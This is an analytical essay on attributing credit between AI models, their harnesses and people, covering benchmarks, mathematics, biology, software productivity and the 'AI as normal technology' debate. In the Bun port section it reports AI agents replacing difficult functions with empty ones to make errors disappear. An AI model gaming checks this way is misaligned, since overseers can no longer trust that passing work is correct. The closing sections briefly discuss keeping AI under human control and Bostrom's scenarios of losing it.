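In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning (the text in which it works out what to do) after every action. The model could still see past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the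 harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed two settings so that its harness kept the reasoning from one action to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced the older part with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. It also gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The last column below is calculated from those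 scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This is a norm of reaction for software, and it supports Lewontin's warning. The Provider Adapter adds 36 to 81 points over the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort. Someone who tested Astra only on the Standard harness would conclude that effort matters a great deal, yet it hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter. This is partly because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. On harder games, effort might matter with both harnesses.

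ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It now publishes both scores. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. OpenAI had argued in July that tests should use the same settings as its products, because its models are trained to work with them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is fair if the aim is to predict what customers will get.

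According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news spread a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which changes both the model and the harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. But its headline understates the model's contribution, because switching from Sol to Astra on the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

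A Shapley calculation can roughly divide that 92-point gain, but it requires Sol's score on the same games with the better harness. That score is missing because OpenAI's experiment used the public games, which seem to be easier for Sol. If the harness multiplies Sol's score by the same factor on both sets, the missing score is about 22%, and 66 of the 92 points are due to the new model and 26 to the new harness. If the missing score is as high as the 38.3% from the public games, the split is 58 and 34. The model's share is larger either way, but the harness's share is large enough that the headline should mention it.

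The comparison with people also depends on the harness. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's report, it did so in the Provider Adapter. The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. Those people kept their reasoning from one move to the next, as the model does in the Provider Adapter, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison.

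### A harness needs a model that can use it

Keeping a model's earlier reasoning helps only if that reasoning contains something useful. Sol scored 38.3% and Astra nearly 100% with much the same two features, though on different sets of games. A record full of mistakes can even do harm. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, ordinary models did worse after errors in the conversation.

The Standard harness shows the same dependence. It lets any model write notes for itself, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two earlier models. Astra made better use of the notes by inventing a compact notation for each game, which recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans so that it could continue from them on the next turn.

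Adding machinery to a harness doesn't always help, either. In ARC Prize's competition for outside developers, one of the prize-winning entries used a template built around GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. ARC Prize noticed that the entry's best-scoring run had all the extra machinery switched off. This is only one entry, but it is the sort of result to expect when a model can't use the machinery in its harness.

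In contrast, Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official 30.16%. If both scores come from the same games, a good harness can raise a weaker model to a nearly perfect score, and the difference between Opus 5 and Astra matters less than it appears from the official scores. But Strands is advertising its own product, and harness developers may build in what they have learned about the games. The model would then start with some of the knowledge it was supposed to discover during the test.

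Johan Land's harness shows how hard it can be to identify what produced a gain. In January 2026, it set a record on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with coloured grids. It was based mainly on GPT-5.2 and combined several ways of generating and comparing solutions. ARC Prize put its score at 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro alone. Land had not trained a new model, but the 19-point difference may reflect extra spending as well as his software, since his system cost about $39 per task and GPT-5.2 Pro about $16. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to spend $39 per task on GPT-5.2 Pro in a simpler way, such as taking the most common answer from repeated attempts.

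Land had lost his lead by February, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without his software. Removing a harness may therefore lower the score a lot for one generation of models and only a little for the next, if the newer models can do what the harness did for the older ones.

The boundary between model and harness can also change during a single run. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another for fights and a third for moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against the screen. By the end, Astra had written much of the useful software around it. Removing those programs to measure what the harness contributes would also remove some of the model's work. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which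 seems right.

### Two Erdős problems

In research, people also choose the question and decide whether the answer is worth anything. A public website collects more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and anyone can try an AI on them. Much of the discussion is public, so readers can follow who did what.

Erdős Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. When a + b equals n, a! × b! always divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n with this still true, while a and b each stay a sizeable fraction of n. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, showed that the excess can be any multiple of the logarithm of n. Nat Sothanaphan, who wrote up the proof for human readers, describes this as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by an AI system autonomously.

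Problem 1026 had more contributors in December 2025. Given a row of positive numbers, you pick out some of them, in order, so that they only rise or only fall. The problem is to find what fraction of the total you can always collect. For k² numbers the answer is 1/k, so for nine numbers it is a third. The AI system Aristotle proved this case. The mathematician Terence Tao, who described the work on his blog, used another AI system, AlphaEvolve, to get numerical estimates for other lengths. Lawrence Wu then noticed a connection with packing small squares into a large one, and a recent theorem about packing completed the solution.

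| Step | Problem 728 | Problem 1026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Erdős | Erdős |
| Making it precise | Contributors to the website | Desmond Weisenberg, on the website |
| Trying an AI on it | Kevin Barreto | Boris Alexeev |
| Finding a proof | The AI systems, after feedback on a first attempt | Aristotle for k² numbers, and people with AI tools for the rest |
| Checking each step | Lean, a program that checks formal proofs | Lean for Aristotle's part, and people for the rest |
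| Comparing it with earlier work | Mathematicians | Mathematicians |

"Autonomous" fairly describes the fourth and fifth rows for problem 728, but not the whole column. Lean can check that each step follows from the last, but not that the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant. People had worked that out, and without them the AI might have produced a correct proof of a statement nobody was interested in.

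Problem 1026 shows a weakness in removal tests. After Aristotle proved the case of k² numbers, Koishi Chan quickly gave another proof, and a 2016 paper turned out to contain the result already. If we remove any one of these three, we still have the theorem, so a removal test gives none of them any credit, even though at least one was needed. The Shapley value gives each a third, so the shares add up to full credit, but it doesn't account for the order of events. The older paper had done little for anyone working on problem 1026 until they knew about it, and Aristotle's proof may have encouraged people to look.

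Tao takes a broader view of the division of labour in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026), an essay written with the art scholar Tanya Klowden. They argue that AI is separating the ability to prove theorems from the reasoning people have used to discover and understand them. A human proof usually comes with an account of which step overcame the main difficulty, which steps were routine, and where else the method might apply. Experienced mathematicians use that account for what Klowden and Tao call a smell test, judging whether an argument deserves trust before they have checked every line.

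AI proofs can wrongly pass that test, because they can look polished and still depend on a blunder such as the claim that every odd number is prime. Formal checking catches the blunder, but somebody still has to explain the proof in a way that helps people solve the next problem. A count of solved problems would miss this contribution, as would any removal test that stops when the proof is complete. An AI may be able to supply the explanation too. Mathematicians were already using chatbots to write and rewrite explanations of the proof of problem 728.

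Klowden and Tao also note that developers often reduce errors by adding independent tests and checks around a model instead of improving its understanding. In that case the gain belongs to the AI system more than to the model. In spring 2026 they wrote that a completely autonomous AI still could not solve deep conjectures, and warned that their judgements might soon be out of date. By July, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. If that claim holds, it suggests they underestimated how difficult a problem AI can solve. Whether the AI was "completely autonomous" depends on which rows of the table one counts.

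### An enzyme with two discoverers

The evidence from biology is harder to follow because less of the work happens in public. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and its DNA contains a distinctive pattern of repeats.

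According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

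NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude recognised the pattern next to it. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how people then tested the idea in the laboratory. They put the repeats into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them. Nobody has shown what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active.

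Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and they appear in a 2023 patent filing that names him as a co-inventor. His group hadn't published its work, but he says it recognised the RNA pattern more than a year before Anthropic did. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about these systems.

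Mestre had also used Claude for years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He worries that this material helped train later versions of the model. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre says he can't be sure, and that coincidences happen when everyone in a field is doing similar work. He finds the overlap suspicious partly because both groups reanalysed the same 2022 experiment, but that experiment was an obvious place to look for RNA from these viruses.

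In this dispute, it is easy to confuse who found the pattern first with how much Claude contributed. If Mestre's dates are right, he was first, even if Claude found the pattern independently. Claude could still have done all the searching by itself. But if it had learned about the pattern from Mestre's drafts, part of the result would be due to his group, whoever published first.

An experiment could do more to answer the second question than further statements from either side. Anthropic could repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts, using the same instructions and harness. If that version also found the repeats, leaked drafts would no longer be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable. Running conventional software for detecting repeats on the same 3,500 candidates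 would also show what Claude added to an ordinary search. Outsiders would need to see the exact prompts to judge how much guidance "high-level direction" included, but according to the Irish Times, Anthropic's report didn't describe them.

A later finding from the same laboratory raised the question of credit again, though this time nobody else claimed the result. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in the cells of animals and many other organisms, and nobody knows what they do. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) relays a report in *Science* that Anthropic's team, with Claude, searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in many bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. The researchers put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen of the genes produced protein they could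 purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles.

Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, told *Science* that it was hard to say how much of the achievement was Claude's and how much came from the company's enormous resources. Each makes the other more useful, because money pays for the laboratory that tests Claude's suggestions, and better suggestions make the laboratory's time more productive. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas found the search results unsurprising and thought the real advance was in the experiments. Anthropic says its account is about how Claude "helped at each step", a more modest claim than the one it made for the enzymes.

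To answer Rome's question, somebody could give the same budget to a comparable team without Claude. We might not learn much from one trial, because discoveries depend heavily on luck. With twenty projects using Claude and twenty without it, we would begin to see what difference Claude makes to a laboratory with that much money, though not what it does for a poor one.

### Contribution, credit and responsibility

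If such a trial found that Claude doubled the number of discoveries, it would show that Claude made a causal contribution, but not who deserves a prize. Electricity also makes a large causal contribution to a modern laboratory's work without being credited as an author.

Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, partly because this encourages people to share what they know, so Mestre's group risked losing credit by waiting. But this rule developed among scientists who could choose whom to tell, and it works badly if researchers suspect that the tool they use to draft papers might pass their ideas to a competitor. That suspicion can change how people work even if Anthropic did nothing wrong with Mestre's drafts. Mestre says he is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. The Irish Times mentions a similar complaint in mathematics, where a leading researcher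 had been using OpenAI's model on a problem before the company announced that it had solved the problem.

Responsibility doesn't follow the size of a contribution either. If the repeats turn out to be unrelated to the enzyme, Anthropic's scientists will have to correct the report, even though an agent noticed the pattern and they may have spent only minutes on that step. Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100%. If two reviewers approve a paper without reading it, neither is only half to blame, because either could have stopped it. The Shapley value would give each of them 50%, which is a sensible way to divide a fine but understates each reviewer's failure.

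## Does speeding up one part of the work speed up the whole?

An AI that drafts perfectly adds little if the person checking its work still rejects half of the usable drafts. Similarly, an AI may write a program ten times as fast as a programmer, but customers may get it only slightly sooner, because somebody still has to decide what the program should do, test it and release it.

### Amdahl's law

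Suppose a job takes one day, and an AI does a share f of it s times as fast. That share now takes f/s of a day, and the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole job:

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The IBM engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in words in his 1967 paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, to explain why computers with many processors would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions in programs of the time managed data and had to run one after another. Amdahl thought programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. A program would then run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the rest.

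| Share of the work made faster | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The last column is 1/(1 − f), the same formula as for a chain reaction below its threshold. If people do the remaining work, cutting their share from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 20 to 100, but a ceiling remains until their share is zero. Removing the last human step therefore has a different effect from shrinking it, though the difference may be small at first. Removing the last 1% raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10 if the AI is ten times as fast, but from 91 to 1,000 if it is a thousand times as fast.

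### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law deals with time and assumes that the quality of the work stays the same. To account for quality, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model in 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each step has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the product depends on all of these multiplied together.

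If each of ten steps preserves 90% of the work's value, the result has 35% of its possible value. Making one step perfect raises that to 39%. Making nine perfect raises it to 90%, with the one remaining human step setting the limit. Improving a single step from 90% to perfect adds about 4 percentage points when the other nine are at 90%, and about 9 when they are at 99%, so an organisation whose people already work carefully gains more from a good AI.

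Combining the two models shows how speeding up one step can reduce the number of working programs. Suppose an AI does half of the work ten times as fast, but the quality of that half falls from 99% to 50%, and nobody notices the faulty programs until the end. The team finishes 1.8 times as many programs as before but produces about 8% fewer working ones.

### Developers with and without AI

Software is a good place to test these ideas because developers' tools record most of the steps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial on the first step, getting a single task done. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used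 the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Amdahl's law doesn't explain the slowdown, because the part that was supposed to get faster got slower. The developers' mistaken estimate is also a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people how much time AI saves them.

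In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, these ten took an estimated 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

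This problem had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Both trials may therefore leave out the tasks where developers value AI most.

Working three times as fast doesn't necessarily produce three times as much value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers could be right if AI tripled people's speed on only 43% to 75% of their work, by Amdahl's law, or if people spent the saved time on less valuable tasks. METR's staff, who know how badly developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The same gap arises inside AI laboratories. Kwa (2026), a METR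 researcher, estimates that an eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic corresponds to more than twice as much output per researcher, though some of his colleagues disagree.

### A company that doubled its output of changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

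The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase is due to AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used AI more. By this cautious estimate, output in April 2026 was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods may count some of AI's effect as general change over time.

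The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become more common relative to other pull requests. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

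Human review didn't keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging.

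The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. The gain was 44% in code begun since 2022, but only 12% and statistically uncertain in older code. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects. Merge and revert counts can't rule out faults that appear only after a year or two, when somebody has to change code that nobody read.

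Recorded human review is scarce elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects show no review, though some project owners may have read the code without leaving a comment.

### From code to users

A merged change must still be released before customers can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

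| What the researchers counted | Level after taking up all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, while releases rose only 30%. Amdahl's law fits the first and last rows if writing code was originally about a quarter of the work of making a release.

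Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that comes next. Elasticity measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a lack of another, and for left and right shoes it is zero. If A is the AI's output, H is the human effort, both start at 1 and both count equally, then an elasticity of 0.25 gives

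output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling A then raises output by 21%, and unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Replacing the 3s with 1s gives Amdahl's law for half the work, which has an elasticity of 0.5 and a maximum gain of 100%. The gains are larger under Amdahl's law because it assumes a worker who finishes one step early can start the next, whereas a reviewer gets no extra hours when somebody else writes faster.

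Demirer and colleagues found no gain beyond releases. They measured how much people used new apps in their first three months by counting ratings or downloads in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. After mid-2025, new apps appeared faster in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Many companies also write software only for their own staff, and any gain there would not appear in these data. Developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, so some of the rise in coding may be due to keen developers choosing to use them.

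These studies disagree less than their headlines do, because they measure different parts of the work:

| Study | Part of the work | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time for one task in a familiar project | 19% longer |
| METR's follow-up | The same, with later tools | 18% shorter for returning developers and 4% for new ones, both uncertain |
| He and colleagues | Proposed changes per developer in one company | 2.09 times in total, 1.46 times by the cautious estimate |
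| Demirer and colleagues | Commits, releases, and use of new apps | 2.8 times, 1.3 times, no rise |

### When people attempt more

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same job before and after part of it is sped up. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that they rarely do. His laboratory had a computer with 1,024 processors and three physics programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Under Amdahl's law, such programs could run at most roughly 110 to 200 times faster than on a single processor, but Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

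Gustafson had changed the question. Scientists with a faster computer don't usually run the old problem in less time. They divide the simulated object more finely until the run takes as long as before. If they still spend a share h of their time on the slow part, they get through

h + (1 − h)s

times as much work. A developer who spends half of each day writing code, now ten times as fast, does in one day what used to take 5.5 days. Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same tool, and both figures are right. The 1.8 is for finishing the old mixture of work sooner, and the 5.5 is for a new mixture with ten times as much code for every hour of everything else.

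The larger figure applies only if the slow part doesn't grow with the fast part. Gustafson's computer took about as long to load a program for a large problem as for a small one. But ten times as much code takes about ten times as long to review. A developer can get around this by having an AI write ten versions of a feature, testing them automatically and submitting only the best one for review. This is a new way to work, much as faster copying let the writer with Engelbart's machine compose differently.

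### Factories built around the motor

Such a change can take decades. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

At first, many factory owners just replaced steam engines with electric motors. One motor turned a long overhead shaft, which drove a group of machines by belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders no longer needed walls strong enough to carry heavy shafts, so they could put up light, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials stopped travelling back and forth. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

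Little of this was possible in an old building, and owners had no good reason to scrap a factory that still made money. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the gain reached nearly every industry. In Amdahl's terms, replacing the steam engine improved only the power supply, while the new layout also improved many other steps.

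David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to technical and social changes together, not to electricity alone. Power became cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, hourly wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices, and firms hired more selectively and kept workers longer. This history shows that a new tool can take decades to have its full effect, but it doesn't show that AI will take as long, since software is much easier to rebuild than a factory.

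### A port in eleven days

One software team did rebuild its way of working in 2026. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves. Their mistakes sometimes made Bun crash. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that a port to Rust would have occupied three engineers for a year, with no time for other improvements, and says his team would never have done it.

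In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, for about $165,000 at list prices. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One wrote a piece of code, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. When the copies repeated a mistake, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of the code. For example, some removed error messages by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

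The port added about a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them all, which is nearly two working years. Sumner read samples and otherwise relied on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks and work on either version. This removed the step that had slowed everything at the company that He and colleagues studied. The port took eleven days, or 3% of the year Sumner estimated it would otherwise have taken. If his estimate is right, the steps that AI did not speed up took at most 3% of the original time.

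This is a single self-reported case, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The port introduced 19 known new faults, which the team has since fixed. The 11 days count only the time until he merged the code. Eight weeks later, the new version was still a preview for most users, though Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been running on it since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that people use the port but not how long it took or what it cost.

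### More output, a queue or a new way of working

A hypothetical team shows when each of these happens. Its writers produce 10 changes a week, and its reviewers can check 12. If AI makes the writers 20% faster, the team delivers 12 changes a week, which is more of the same. If AI doubles the writers' speed, they produce 20 changes a week, but the team still delivers 12. The other eight join a queue each week, so it reaches 80 after ten weeks.

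The writers could spend their spare time reviewing, which would give the team the gain that Amdahl's law allows. The team could also review less, which would empty the review queue at once. At the company He and colleagues studied, people handed much of the checking to AI, and it is too early to say whether this method is better or only less careful. To find out, somebody would have to compare the faults that appear over several years in code people had read and code they hadn't.

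A new way of working begins when people change the slow step or take on jobs that weren't worth doing before. Sumner did both, but only because his team had spent years writing tests that could check the work in place of a reader. A team without such tests would have to write them first, which might take the year it hoped to save.

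## Would AI working without people be a change in kind?

Sumner replaced human readers with tests, but he still chose the job and directed the agents. Under Amdahl's law, human steps limit the overall speed until the last one is removed. Whether AI working entirely alone would differ in some deeper way depends largely on what we compare it with.

### People with their tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously. They think most people are wrong to compare it to a separate species. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea.

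They begin by claiming that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. They say AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe their power to tools more than to biology. A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, points out that nobody would expect a time traveller from the prehistoric savanna to predict an election, while a modern team with roughly the same brains does much better using polls and statistics.

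If tools made that difference, the fair comparison for an AI is with people who use it, not with people who have no tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A program that can work out the best route for every ambulance in a city has no power over the ambulances until somebody connects it to the dispatch system. They say that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should lie there so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

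They make an exception for chess, where they admit that a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He divides the limits on human ability into computational ones, as in chess, intrinsic ones, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster computation helps most with the computational limits. A medical researcher who lacks the results of a trial can't get them by thinking faster.

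### Does the person still contribute?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that the comparison is true "by construction". If the unit is always a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person.

The objection is correct about one version of the claim, which is that a person with an AI never does worse in principle than the AI alone, because the person can always accept whatever it proposes. No experiment could refute this version, and it would hold even if the person approved everything unread. But the claim can be false of real pairs. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

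The critique also observes that AI systems can use tools. This is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because if power comes from tools and not from biology, their argument doesn't require the user to be biological. They must then rely on their other distinction and argue that people can keep control over which tools an AI system may use. The history of human tools doesn't establish this, because it is a claim about institutions.

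One of the critique's examples is weaker than it looks. The critique says that people predicted the shapes of proteins with about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But the earlier results also came from researchers using software, and another group of researchers built AlphaFold. The example shows that a tool improved greatly, but not that biologists who use AlphaFold do worse than AlphaFold alone.

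Whether a person contributes or only causes delay depends on the job. Suppose an AI system places 60 orders an hour for a hospital supplier, and each wrong order costs $1,000. A clerk who earns $50 an hour checks every order and catches half of the mistakes. If one order in 100 is wrong, she saves $300 an hour. At one in 600 she saves $50, which just covers her wages, and at one in 10,000 she saves $3. If each mistake costs $1 million instead, her checks cover her wages until the error rate falls below one in 600,000.

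So a gradual improvement in the AI can lead the supplier to remove the clerk quite suddenly, and people should stay longest where mistakes do the most harm. But after the clerk is gone, managers still decide what the supplier should buy, and they can switch the system off. An AI system can work for days without anyone checking its steps and still be under human control in the sense that matters to Narayanan and Kapoor. Chess is a poor guide to this part of the dispute, because the rules fix the goal and a lost game does little harm.

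### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known account of what people might face if they lost that control, describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, somewhat as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

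Speed and number are differences in degree, but large enough ones can act like differences in kind. If a mind ran a million times as fast as ours, it could do almost four months' worth of human thinking while a human colleague gave it a ten-second answer. At that ratio, waiting for a person's advice would take up nearly all of the elapsed time, however good the advice was.

One test for a difference in kind was whether more time or more copies would let the weaker side catch up. By that test, Bostrom's first two forms differ from us only in degree, because enough people with enough time could do the same work. A deadline changes this, as in the pharmacy example, and a competitor can impose a deadline on almost any job. If one firm designs a product in a week and another takes a year to design an equally good one, customers will already have the first firm's product when the second firm finishes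 51 weeks later.

Only quality superintelligence would stay out of people's reach however long they worked. The evidence for it is also the weakest, since the main precedent is the gap between species. Bostrom thought each form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A speed superintelligence might therefore begin as a difference in degree and later produce a difference in kind, much as Engelbart's faster copying led to a new way of writing.

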